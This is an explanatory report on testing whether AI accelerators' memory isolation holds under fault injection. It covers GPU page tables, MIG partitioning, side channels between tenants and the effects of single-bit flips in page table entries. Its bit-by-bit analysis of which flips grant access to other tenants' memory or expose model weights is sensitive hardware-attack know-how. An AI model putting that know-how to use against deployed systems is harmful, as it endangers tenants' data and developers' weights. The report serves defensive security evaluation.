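# Whether AI accelerators' memory protection holds under physical fault injection

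## How accelerators separate workloads, and what a physical fault is

An AI accelerator is a chip that runs neural networks, together with its attached memory. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. The memory holds the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what the network computes, along with users' prompts and intermediate results. Several customers may share one accelerator, and the weights may be very valuable to the company that trained them. The hardware and its software therefore confine each program to its own region of memory, and some products also encrypt the memory's contents.

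Fault injection means physically disturbing a chip on purpose so that it computes, stores or transfers a wrong value. Researchers have long used it on smart cards and small embedded processors, where a well-timed error can skip a password check or reveal a key. An accelerator's memory protection also depends on the bits that make up an address, a permission flag or the result of a comparison. Evaluating that protection requires knowing whether one wrong bit can let a workload read or change another workload's data, or can expose or alter model weights.

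### One weight, from disk to multiplication

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight language model, has 1.6 trillion weights and takes up 805 GB on disk. To load them, a program usually maps the weight file into its own address space, and the host computer's operating system reads the file from the drive into host memory. The program then requests a block of accelerator memory and orders a copy, either directly from the mapped file or through a staging buffer. *UMLoad* (2026) describes this sequence in llama.cpp and other common inference programs, which follow it even when the main processor and the GPU share one memory. A direct memory access (DMA) engine, a circuit that moves data without occupying a processor, carries the bytes across the link between host and accelerator.

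NVIDIA offers a shortcut in which the DMA engine of the drive or network card writes directly into GPU memory, bypassing the host's processor and memory. Host software that would normally check the data in transit then cannot do so. Where a GPU can read host memory directly, a program can also leave the weights in the mapped file pages and compute on them there, as *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) proposes.

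Once the weight is in accelerator memory, the chip fetches it whenever a calculation needs it. On an NVIDIA GPU, the weight travels through a shared level-2 cache to one of the streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do the computing. There it may pass through other small memories, which MLC's *GPU Execution Model* lists as shared memory, tensor memory and registers, before a circuit multiplies it by an input value. A TPU is organized similarly. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as a matrix-multiplication core with its own on-chip memory, attached to a stack of fast external memory.

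A model weight spends far longer in GPU memory than it does being loaded. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed the loading of DeepSeek-V4-Pro onto four GPUs of an NVIDIA GB300 system, with 217 GB going to each. The link from the host could have delivered each share in about 1.2 seconds, but two existing loaders took 45 to 67 seconds, even with the file already in host memory. Once loaded, the weight stays in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and the chip reads that copy repeatedly. An error during loading can therefore have very different consequences from an error during a later read, even if both flip the same bit.

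### GDDR, LPDDR and HBM

Accelerators use three families of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which differ mainly in speed, power consumption and position. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The cells are arranged in rows, and because the charge leaks away, the memory has to refresh every row at short intervals.

GDDR chips sit on the circuit board around the GPU and are used in gaming and workstation cards. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the GDDR6 memory of one such card, the RTX A6000. LPDDR is the low-power family, common in phones, robots and other edge devices, where the processor and the GPU usually share it. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 GB of it in eight packages beside the main chip. Data centres usually use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies, connect them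 with vertical wires through the silicon, and mount the stack next to the processor inside the same package. This makes HBM faster. Zhu and colleagues list 8 TB per second for the HBM of each GB300 GPU, and measured about 500 GB per second for the LPDDR memory of each host processor.

The wires to HBM are harder to tap than those to GDDR or LPDDR because they stay inside the package, while the wires between a GPU and its GDDR or LPDDR chips usually run across a board that an attacker can expose with a screwdriver. HBM is still vulnerable to some disturbances, since the package draws its power from the board and heats up.

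### The parts that guard the weight

A program on the accelerator uses only a virtual address for the weight, which hardware converts into the physical address where the data is stored. This step is called address translation. The driver, privileged software on the host, allocates memory for each process and builds its page tables. Each page table entry (PTE) records which physical page a virtual page maps to, and with what access rights. The memory management unit (MMU), called the GMMU on a GPU, applies these entries to each access and blocks those that have no valid mapping. A small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), stores recent translations so that the hardware doesn't have to search the tables every time.

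Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA GPUs store their page tables in GPU memory. The tables that keep two customers apart are therefore stored in the same kind of DRAM cells as the customers' data, and are open to the same kinds of error.

The memory controller sits behind the MMU and converts a physical address into signals for a particular memory chip, row and column. Some products encrypt data at this stage. On NVIDIA GPUs, a small processor called the GPU System Processor runs trusted firmware that initialises the chip and manages its resources. Other designs have a comparable security processor, and all these designs depend on that processor executing its instructions correctly.

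The host also needs protection from the accelerator, because a device that can perform DMA could otherwise read or overwrite any part of host memory. The IOMMU, a unit on the host, limits which host memory a device may reach. For speed, a device can cache the translations that the IOMMU supplies. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) explains that once the device holds a translation, it sends physical addresses directly and makes no further translation request. For those accesses, whether the boundary holds depends on a value stored in the device.

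Operators who put several customers on one GPU can choose how much of the hardware to divide. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run side by side and shares the GPU among them in software. Its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each partition its own computing blocks, memory capacity and portion of the level-2 cache. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) treats MIG as the practical upper bound on isolation in NVIDIA's products.

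Even so, MIG partitions share some hardware, and they also share the driver when they run in containers. Nazaraliyev and colleagues examined the Grace Hopper chip, which joins a processor and a GPU, and found that all MIG partitions share one pool of the counters used to decide when a page of memory should move from host to GPU. They used this pool to pass about 8,500 bits per second between partitions that should have been isolated. NVIDIA answered that it did not regard the finding as a security issue, partly because the leak is coarse. The researchers did not inject faults or read another customer's memory directly. The sharing matters for a fault evaluation because an error in a shared part may spread from one partition to another.

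### Isolation, confidentiality and integrity

Isolation means that a workload can read and write only the memory assigned to it. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can learn what the memory holds. Integrity means that a read returns what the rightful owner last wrote. A mechanism can provide one of these properties without providing another, and memory encryption is the standard example.

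The Jetson Orin and Thor computers encrypt their DRAM by default with AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. This keeps the data confidential even if someone taps the wires to the memory. But if a disturbance flips a single bit of an encrypted block, the hardware still decrypts the block on the next read and returns 16 bytes that bear no relation to the original. It doesn't detect the change because AES-XTS includes no check on whether the data has been altered. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern on real devices, where faults corrupted at least 16 bytes at a time, often aligned to the block boundaries.

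If the block held weights in the common bfloat16 format, it contained eight of them, and all eight are now random. Trained weights are mostly smaller than 1 in magnitude. But eight of a bfloat16 number's sixteen bits are the exponent, which sets its scale, so a random one has a 65 in 256 chance of being at least 2^64 in magnitude, infinite, or not a number (NaN). The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight weights is about 90 percent. Without encryption, the same flip would have changed one bit of one weight, possibly with no visible effect. Encryption helps by taking away the attacker's control over the new value, but it doesn't stop the weights from changing. Detecting the change requires another mechanism, such as a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed tag stored with the data.

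### Ways of causing a fault

The methods differ in what they disturb, how close the attacker has to get, and how precisely the attacker can aim. The table's ratings come from two surveys. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* (Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2021) rates the five methods that need equipment at the device, and *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) rates voltage and frequency changes made under software control. Neither set of ratings covers Rowhammer, so its entries are descriptions.

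| Method | What it disturbs | Access it needs | Precision in place | Precision in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | The power supply of the chip | Supply lines on the board | Low | Moderate |
| Clock glitch | The signal that paces the circuits | The clock signal | Low | High |
| Voltage or frequency set by software | The same, through the chip's power management | Privileged software, no contact | Low | Medium |
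| Electromagnetic pulse | Circuits beneath a coil | A coil close to the chip | Moderate | Moderate |
| Laser | Small groups of transistors, or single ones | Exposed silicon | High | High |
| Heating | Everything that gets warm, memory cells included | A heat source at the device | Low | Low |
| Rowhammer | Charge in neighbouring memory rows | An ordinary program | Single bits, but only in weak cells | Loose |

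A glitch is a short disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, group the two kinds together because either can make a circuit store a result before the correct one has arrived. The supply feeds the whole chip, so a voltage glitch is hard to confine to one circuit. Clock glitches allow exact timing, but Shepherd and colleagues note that an internal circuit on modern chips generates the working clock from the external one and filters out much of the interference. Many processors also let privileged software set voltage and frequency to save energy. Researchers have used these controls to cause faults on phones without touching the hardware, although they first needed control of the operating system's kernel.

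Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI) uses a pulsed magnetic field from a coil held near the chip to induce currents in a region of the circuits below, rather than in a single transistor. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) classes it as non-invasive, while *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) classes it as semi-invasive. For an accelerator, this label matters less than the need to get past the cooling. Horvath and colleagues had to remove the heatsink or the enclosure and cool the chip by other means. In a data centre, an attacker would need time alone with an opened server to do this, whereas the owner of a robot can do it at home.

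A laser can change individual bits, but the attacker must first open the chip's package, which may destroy the chip. Liu and colleagues cite single-bit faults on chips with 45-nanometre features, with some limitations even at that size. Today's accelerators are made with much finer processes, so the same precision may not carry over. Focused ion beams are more precise than lasers but cost more than $100,000, and Shepherd and colleagues knew of no public case of their use against a phone's main chip.

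Heat is the crudest method, but it can still defeat memory protection. In 2003 Govindavajhala and Appel heated a computer's memory with a 50-watt lamp until bits flipped. They couldn't control which bits flipped, but their program had filled the memory with so many small data structures that a random flip was likely to damage one in a way the program could exploit. According to Oren Lab's *Fault Attacks*, a university course text, the program could then reach memory that the Java language should have kept from it.

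Rowhammer requires no special equipment or physical access. A program repeatedly activates certain memory rows, which makes cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster, and some of those cells lose their bit before the next refresh. The attacker cannot choose which cells are weak, so valuable data has to be placed where a weak cell already is. Lin and colleagues carried out the attack on a GPU with only the right to run ordinary user code. They worked on GDDR6 with error correction switched off, and excluded server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3 because nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on those at the time. Flipped bits can also leak information. The Oren Lab text describes RAMBleed, an attack on a conventional computer in which flips in the attacker's own memory depended on the secret data next to it. The researchers read a server's private key at 0.31 bits per second, with 82 percent accuracy.

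The price of equipment rules out few attackers. Liu and colleagues put voltage and clock equipment at $50 to $600, electromagnetic equipment at $4,000 to more than $10,000, and lasers at $500 to more than $50,000. Their lower figure for electromagnetic equipment looks too high, because Horvath and colleagues caused faults on a Jetson with a set-up that costs less than $1,000. The skill and patience an attack requires are harder to estimate. *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) notes that it is generally difficult to determine exactly why a fault injection succeeded, and an evaluator checking whether a fix works faces the same difficulty.

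### How long a fault lasts

Papers use conflicting terms for how long a fault lasts. Shepherd and colleagues call a fault transient if it disappears with a reset or when the disturbance stops, but in the Oren Lab text a flipped bit in main memory counts as permanent, although a reboot clears it. For an accelerator, it matters whether a fault is transient, persistent or permanent. A transient fault affects a value while it is being moved or used, but the stored original stays correct. A persistent fault leaves a wrong value in storage until something overwrites it, reloads it or resets the device. A permanent fault survives a restart because it has damaged the hardware or changed something the device keeps without power.

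The same brief pulse can produce any of the three, depending on where the weight is when it strikes. If the pulse corrupts the weight on its way from memory to the computing blocks, one calculation goes wrong but the next read is correct. If it strikes during loading, the wrong weight is stored in memory and affects every later answer that uses it. Horvath and colleagues report that two widely used inference programs, Ollama and vLLM, do not check weights once they are in memory, so the error stays until someone reloads the model. If the wrong value reaches the file on disk, reloading the model also reloads the error.

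How long a wrong address translation lasts also depends on where it is stored. A wrong TLB entry lasts until the hardware replaces or discards it, which may be a very short time. If the error is in a page table, it remains until the driver rewrites the entry, and the hardware can load it into the TLB again each time it consults the table.

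## Stating what must be protected, and against which attacker

A requirement is testable if two people who watch the same experiment would agree on whether the accelerator met it. "The GPU keeps its tenants apart" is too vague for that. It doesn't settle how the tenants share the GPU, what an attacker may do to it, or which result would count as a failure. A testable version for one particular case could run like this:

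> This requirement applies to this GPU model and driver version, with error correction on and the GPU split into hardware partitions. A tenant who can run any code in one partition must not be able, in 500 hours of trying, to make a read in another partition return a wrong value without the GPU reporting an error.

The test covers only faults that the tenant's access allows, so it includes Rowhammer but not faults injected with a coil above the chip. The driver version matters because the driver builds the page tables. The requirement must include the error-correction setting because operators don't always turn error correction on; Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out workstation GPUs with it off by default. A crash or a reported error would count as a pass even though the victim loses work, so anyone who needs the service to keep running needs a separate requirement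 for that. The requirement has a time limit because no test can show that a fault will never succeed. The 500 hours is only an example, and a real limit should depend on how long the attacker could keep trying.

### What there is to protect

The first asset is the secrecy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on secrecy because a thief who has the weights can run the model cheaply and without any of the developer's restrictions. It considers only theft and leaves out the second asset, the integrity of the weights, so an evaluator who uses its framework will leave integrity out too. Integrity can matter even when secrecy does not. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the developer has published it. A robot that runs a published model still needs the weights its maker tested. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart,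 Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard based on RAND's highest security level, covers integrity and availability as well as secrecy.

The third asset is other tenants' data, which covers their prompts, intermediate results and any cryptographic keys their programs hold in GPU memory. The fourth is the host, which needs protection even when one customer has the whole GPU. Lin and colleagues took over a host from an ordinary GPU program with the IOMMU switched on, without needing a second tenant.

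Requirements on memory cannot cover everything worth protecting. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the design knowledge behind a model, which is held in source code, documents and people's heads. Someone could reveal that knowledge in a single conversation.

### Attackers, by the access they have

RAND sorts attackers by resources into five classes, from least to most capable: amateurs, professional opportunists, criminal syndicates and insiders, standard operations by leading state agencies, and those agencies' few top-priority operations. Security levels SL1 to SL5 match these classes. For fault injection, it is more useful to sort attackers by access first, because access determines which methods they can use, and then by resources, which determine how well they can use them.

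A co-tenant can run code on the GPU but can't touch the board. In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) assume an attacker who controls one rented virtual machine, has no special privileges, and shares a physical GPU with the victim. Such an attacker can keep trying for as long as the rental lasts.

An attacker with a few minutes beside an edge device, such as a delivery robot waiting at a kerb, can use physical methods but has little time to aim them there. However, the attacker can buy the same model, study it for months at home, and use those few minutes only for the attack itself. An evaluator should therefore allow unlimited preparation on another unit and restrict only the time at the target.

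An operator who owns the machine has time, tools and privileged software, and can restart the device after every failed attempt. For example, a customer may want to keep a model secret from a cloud company or one of its employees, or a robot manufacturer may want to stop a buyer from copying the model inside the robot.

A supply-chain actor changes the chip, the board or the firmware before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture can bypass all other protections. Fault testing does little against this attacker, since a result from one sample holds only for units built the same way. The draft standard relies on vetting suppliers and inspecting hardware by radiography, material analysis and electrical tests.

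### Ways of sharing an accelerator

A co-tenant's access depends on how the operator divides the GPU. Jin and colleagues describe NVIDIA's sharing modes, as do *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) and *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026).

| Mode | How tenants share the GPU | What enforces the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Whole device | One tenant has all of it | The driver and the IOMMU, towards the host |
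| Time slicing (the default) | Programs take turns on all the computing blocks, and their data stays in one memory | A scheduler in the GPU, and a separate page table for each program |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Programs run at the same time in one GPU context | Software |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU) | Virtual machines take turns on the computing blocks, and each has its own part of the memory | A manager program in the hypervisor, and separate address spaces |
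| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | Partitions run at the same time, each with its own computing blocks, cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels | Hardware partitioning, and page tables |

Zhang and colleagues advise against MPS for tenants who don't trust one another, because it doesn't separate their address spaces or contain their errors. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe container systems that use MPS to run different users' programs side by side. Before testing such a system, an evaluator should find out what separation MPS provides on that GPU and driver, because it may provide none.

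AMD's MI300X has a partitioning mode called CPX, which resembles NVIDIA's MIG. Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPU to test their attack on, so their evidence covers only NVIDIA GPUs.

### What leaks without any fault

Researchers have got information across these boundaries without injecting faults. An evaluator needs to know about these leaks before testing, or they might attribute an existing leak to the injected faults.

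Zhang and colleagues worked out the structure of the TLBs in several GPUs by exploiting the fact that a GPU does not automatically update its TLB when a page table changes. They repeatedly had the GPU load a translation into the TLB, changed the corresponding page table entry, and made further accesses that might evict the old translation. When they used the address again, the page they reached showed whether the old translation was still cached. They found that MIG partitions share the last-level TLB, so a program in one partition could signal to another by evicting its translations. On a commercial cloud, the signal reached 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8 percent accuracy. The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which has an NVIDIA co-author, still describes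 the last-level TLB as shared.

That channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, but Jin and colleagues spied on victims without one, in vGPU systems where the virtual machines never run at the same time. Traces of one machine's activity stay in the TLB when the next one runs. The researchers used these traces to identify the web pages that virtual desktop users visited, with up to 91 percent accuracy, and to detect hidden opponents in a video game. NVIDIA decided that this was not a bug, but told the researchers that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better.

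The level-2 cache, which MIG does partition, leaks too. Gu and colleagues examined memory barriers on an H100. A barrier forces earlier memory operations to finish before later ones begin, and the GPU issues one whenever a program launches a new piece of GPU code. Barriers in one partition slow down a certain kind of read in the others. An attacker who times their own reads can tell which language model a neighbour is running and estimate how many tokens (pieces of words) are in its input and output.

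PAGE404, the attack on the Grace Hopper chip by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, exploits the shared pool of page-move counters. The pool holds only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and a page moves to the GPU after 256 reads. To send a 1, a program accesses enough pages to push out the receiver's counter, and the receiver detects the 1 when its page fails to move on time.

A second version of the attack uses the driver, which handles page moves for all tenants one at a time, so the delay before a page moves depends on what the neighbours are doing. The researchers used these delays to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72 percent when they trained the classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's. They also estimated the number of tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6, though only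 for one small model and 20 prompts. NVIDIA replied, among other things, that tenants who distrust each other do not share the NVLink connection. The researchers answered that the attack doesn't require them to share it. They propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating the driver's work for each tenant.

Renting a whole GPU keeps other tenants off that chip, but not off the GPUs linked to it. *NVBleed* (2025) reports timing leaks over NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a server. *Veiled Pathways* found further leaks under MPS, through changes in the memory's clock frequency and through use of the video and image engines. It also built a channel that bypasses MIG.

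All of these attacks reveal a neighbour's activity or carry messages between cooperating programs, and none reads a neighbour's memory directly. The requirement should therefore distinguish between learning about another tenant and reading the contents of its memory. The MIG systems in these experiments would fail a requirement that forbids a tenant to learn anything about another, even without fault injection. If the requirement forbids only reading another tenant's memory, a fault test would still be informative.

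The requirement should also state how much data may leak. At 31,000 bits per second, copying the 805 GB of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take more than six years, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a hundredth of a second. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues also relies on the weights' size, calling for a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth so that copying them takes too long to be worthwhile. Such a cap cannot protect something as short as a key, so the requirement should allow no leakage of keys.

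### Whether physical attack counts

A vendor's threat model sets out which attackers a product should withstand. Thiergart and colleagues state that for AI accelerators "commercial threat models exclude physical attacks". That statement doesn't distinguish between NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, or between a voltage glitch and a tapped memory wire, so a buyer needs the exact wording of the threat model for the specific product.

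The best reason for the exclusion is that securing the building protects against physical attacks better than hardening the chip. RAND's measures for SL2 already include guarded data centres that admit only authorised people, and at SL4 the operator also bans devices near the machines that hold the weights. A chip maker cannot control who opens a server. If it hardened every chip against fault injection, all customers would pay for protection that most of them get from restricting physical access, and an attacker with a good enough laboratory might still defeat it.

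This reasoning assumes that whoever has the key to the building can be trusted. In confidential computing, the customer does not make that assumption. The workload runs in a hardware-protected environment that is meant to exclude even the machine's operator. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the aim as keeping data confidential and intact while in use on a public cloud, and NVIDIA has offered this for GPUs since its Hopper generation. If the threat model leaves out physical attack, the protection covers an operator who misuses the software but not one who opens the server. Researchers with physical access have already attacked both the memory bus and attestation, the signed statement by which hardware proves what it is and what it runs. Accelerators in robots do not even have a guarded building around them.

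RAND's recommendations on confidential computing have the same gap. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that the technology was the right next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024, and RAND lists it among the measures for SL4. Attackers at that level include state agencies, and RAND's 38 ways of stealing weights include direct physical access and breaking through hardware security. An organisation that adopts a commercial product to reach SL4 must therefore get its physical protection elsewhere. RAND does ask for such protection, through more guards, complete access logs and four independent layers of security. These measures work for a developer with its own data centre, but much less well for one that rents.

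It is uncertain how much physical attack adds to the overall risk. RAND's experts gave widely differing estimates for physical intrusion, and they disagreed about the top levels in general. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A cautious draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, including the computing cores, and suggests that the chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to press vendors for such features while the chips are still being designed, because the features take years to develop. But the draft lets each organisation choose the mechanism and sets no level of attack that a chip must survive, so nobody can yet test an accelerator against it.

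Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is defensible for a shared card whose tenants trust the operator. It is hard to defend for a confidential GPU, which customers rent because they don't trust the operator, and harder still for a robot kept in a stranger's garage.

### Three settings worked out

The table applies the four attackers to three cases. In the first, several customers share one cloud GPU through MIG and trust the cloud company. In the second, a customer who distrusts the cloud company rents a whole GPU in confidential mode; Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combines this mode with MIG. In the third, a manufacturer sells a robot that contains a private model.

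"Device" means the hardware itself must withstand the attacker, so it needs a fault test. "Site" means guards and locks provide the protection, "supplier" means vetting and inspection do, and "trust" means the customer accepts the operator's word. A dash marks a case that doesn't arise, usually because the asset already belongs to the attacker. For the robot, "others' data" means recordings of its owner's home.

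| Setting and attacker | Weights kept secret | Weights kept unaltered | Others' data | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared cloud card** | | | | |
| Runs code only | Device | Device | Device | Device |
| Minutes beside it | Site | Site | Site | Site |
| Operator | Trust | Trust | Trust | – |
| Supply chain | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| **Rented confidential GPU** | | | | |
| Runs code only (the customer) | – | – | – | Device |
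| Minutes beside it | Device | Device | – | Site |
| Operator | Device | Device | – | – |
| Supply chain | Supplier | Supplier | – | Supplier |
| **Robot** | | | | |
| Runs code only (an installed app) | Device | Device | Device | Device |
| Minutes beside it | Device | Device | Device | Device |
| Operator (the owner) | Device | Device, if the maker answers for its behaviour | – | – |
| Supply chain | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |

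For the confidential GPU, "device" must include the host's processor. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment in that processor, so a fault there could undo the protection even if the GPU works correctly.

Each "device" entry needs its own requirement. For the robot's weights and a stranger with a few minutes of access, it might read: "An attacker who has prepared on identical robots, and then has ten minutes with this one using equipment costing up to $10,000, must not be able to make it act on altered weights without the robot detecting the change and stopping safely." The evaluator must then find the places in the hardware where a single wrong bit could break that requirement.

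## Following a memory access to see what one wrong bit would do

An evaluator can find many of the dangerous bits before injecting any fault by following one memory access through the accelerator. At each step, the evaluator works out what a wrong bit would change, whether a later check would catch it, and how long the error would last. NVIDIA GPUs suit this exercise because NVIDIA has published the layout of their page tables, and researchers have inspected the tables on real cards. In this example, a program reads one model weight on a 48 GB card with error correction switched off.

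### Finding the program's page tables

The MMU first locates the program's page tables through an instance block, a 4 KB record in memory that holds the state of one program's context on the GPU. According to NVIDIA's reference file for its Volta generation, the block contains the page-table base, the physical address of the topmost table.

If a flipped bit made the base point to another tenant's topmost table, the program would gain access to that tenant's entire address space. The MMU would translate addresses correctly but use the wrong tables, and no later check would catch the error. A random flip is unlikely to make the base point to such a table, because very few of the memory's millions of pages hold one. Most wrong bases would point to data that isn't a valid table, and the access would probably end in an error.

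Several command queues can share a context, and the GPU may load it from any queue's instance block, so the driver has to write the base into every block. If a fault corrupts only one copy, the error appears only when the GPU loads that copy, so a short test could easily miss it.

### Down through the directories

The MMU starts at the base and goes through four directories, PD3 to PD0, to reach a last-level table. At each level, it uses a few bits of the virtual address to choose an entry, which holds the physical address of the next table. NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* gives the sizes for 49-bit virtual addresses.

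| Table | Address bits used | Entries | Memory one entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD3 | 2 | 4 | 128 TB |
| PD2 | 9 | 512 | 256 GB |
| PD1 | 9 | 512 | 512 MB |
| PD0 | 8 | 256 | 2 MB |
| Last level, 64 KB pages | 5 | 32 | 64 KB |
| Last level, 4 KB pages | 9 | 512 | 4 KB |

Errors higher up affect more memory. A single PD2 entry can cover every weight on the card.

When a bit flips in a directory's pointer, the MMU reads another page of memory as if it were a table. If that page is all zeros, the MMU finds only invalid entries and reports a fault. If the page holds bfloat16 weights, each 8-byte entry is four weights, and the bit that marks the entry as valid is the lowest bit of one of them. That bit is close to random, so about half the entries would look valid, although nonsense in their other fields would keep some of them from working.

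The worst case is a page that actually holds page tables. Lin and colleagues found that the driver packs its tables into 2 MB regions. A flip in any of the nine lowest bits of a table's page number moves the pointer by at most 1 MB and keeps it in the same region, so it may well land on another table. Whether that table could belong to another tenant depends on how the driver fills the regions. NVIDIA documents little about this, and Lin and colleagues had to modify the driver and dump the GPU's memory to find the tables.

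### The entry that selects the page

According to Lin and colleagues, the lowest 8 bits of each 64-bit entry in the last-level table are flags. The next 46 bits are the page frame number, which is the physical address without its last 12 bits. The entry can omit those 12 bits because the smallest page is 4 KB.

Fernandes, in *[PATCH RFC v6 11/26] nova-core*, divides the entry more finely for the Turing, Ampere and Ada generations. Fernandes, an NVIDIA engineer, wrote these definitions for a new Linux driver. In them, only entries for host memory use all 46 bits as a frame number. In entries for the GPU's own memory, the frame number has 25 bits, and the other bits have other uses. The table applies to an entry for GPU memory. Its last two columns are inferred from the published meaning of each field, and nobody has tested every row.

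| Bits | Field | Flip that causes an error report | Flip that may pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Valid | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1: an unused entry becomes active |
| 1–2 | Aperture (which memory) | Only if the new target refuses the access | The access goes to another GPU or to the host |
| 3 | Volatile (bypass the cache) | None | No effect while the entry is valid |
| 4 | Encryption | Unclear | Unclear; the Pascal document says to leave it at 0 |
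| 5 | Privileged | 0 to 1 | 1 to 0: ordinary programs can use the page |
| 6 | Read-only | 0 to 1, at the next write | 1 to 0: the program can write to the page |
| 7 | Atomic operations disabled | 0 to 1, at the next such operation | 1 to 0: the program can use them |
| 8–32 | Frame number | None, if the new page exists | The access goes to a different page |
| 33–35 | Number of another GPU | None | No effect on GPU memory |
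| 36–53 | Compression tag | Possibly, on compressed pages | Possibly wrong data, on compressed pages |
| 54–55 | Not assigned | None known | None known |
| 56–63 | Kind (data layout) | A kind the GPU does not support | Possibly scrambled data |

A flip in the valid bit or one of the three access-right flags leaves a record only if it takes a right away. The access then causes a fault, which NVIDIA's driver logs as Xid 31, its code for an MMU error. Fernandes's code fills unused entries with zeros, and zero also means "GPU memory", "not privileged", "not read-only" and "frame 0". Setting the valid bit of an unused entry would therefore let the program read and write the first 4 KB of GPU memory.

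A lost valid bit normally gets noticed, but not if the entry's volatile bit is 1. In that case, the MMU treats the range as deliberately empty and redirects the access to a dummy page without reporting a fault. Entries for host memory can have the volatile bit set. If one of them loses its valid bit, the program's writes go to the dummy page, and its reads no longer return its own data.

### Flipping the frame number

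The 48 GB card holds 12,582,912 pages of 4 KB, so a frame number needs 24 bits. Flipping bit *k* of the frame number, counting from 0, moves the target up or down by 4 KB × 2^*k*. Flipping bit 0 moves it to the next or previous page, bit 12 moves it by 16 MB, and bit 23 by 32 GB. The flips that Lin and colleagues observed on a 48 GB card fit this formula, with distances from 16 MB to 32 GB.

Suppose that the card's memory occupies a continuous range of physical addresses starting at zero. A flip in any of bits 0 to 21 then always leads to a page that exists. Bits 22 and 23 together select one of four 16 GB blocks, but the card has memory in only three of them, so flipping either bit would redirect a third of the pages to the missing block. Averaged over all 24 bits, about 97 percent of flips lead to memory that exists.

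Of the 22 remaining bits in the 46-bit field, only bit 24 of the frame number can point to memory that doesn't exist on this card. Flipping it moves the target by 64 GB, past the end of the memory. The other 21 bits belong to the GPU number and the compression tag. An evaluator who mistook all 22 for frame bits and expected each flip to cause an obvious failure would misread the results.

The count changes on newer hardware. Fernandes (2026), in *[PATCH v1 08/16] gpu*, describes the format for Hopper and later GPUs, which has six levels of tables, 57-bit virtual addresses and a single 40-bit frame number for every kind of memory. An 80 GB H100 needs 25 of those bits, so a flip in any of the other 15 leads beyond the installed memory. The flags have also moved, so a flip in bit 5 can remove the privileged mark on an Ampere card but write protection on a Hopper card.

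### Larger pages

The driver normally gives programs 2 MB pages. For these, the MMU stops at PD0, whose 16-byte entry contains the translation itself. Mapping the whole 48 GB this way takes fewer entries than smaller pages would.

| Page size | Entries for 48 GB | Size of these entries | Bits that select a page | Such bits in all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 12,582,912 | 96 MB | 24 | 302 million |
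| 64 KB | 786,432 | 6 MB | 20 | 15.7 million |
| 2 MB | 24,576 | 384 KB | 15 | 369,000 |

With 2 MB pages, a random flip in memory is about 800 times less likely to hit one of these bits than with 4 KB pages. But each hit misdirects 512 times as much memory, so the expected amount of misdirected memory falls only by a factor of 1.6. Large pages help most when even one such error is unacceptable.

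For a 2 MB page, the nine lowest bits of the frame number should be zero, because the page must start at a multiple of 2 MB. Flipping any higher bit of the frame number moves the address by at least 2 MB. NVIDIA's format document doesn't specify whether the hardware ignores the nine lowest bits, uses them or reports an error when one is set.

Bit 0 is a weak point in PD0 because it tells the MMU whether an entry is a 2 MB page or a pointer to another table. If it flips from 1 to 0 in the entry for a 2 MB page, the MMU reads the aperture code for GPU memory as the directory code for "invalid", and should report a fault if the other half of the entry is zero. A flip from 0 to 1 can be worse. In Fernandes's code for the older format, an entry that leads only to 4 KB pages has zeros in its lower half, so setting bit 0 would map the first 2 MB of GPU memory as a writable page.

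### Cached translations and the access check

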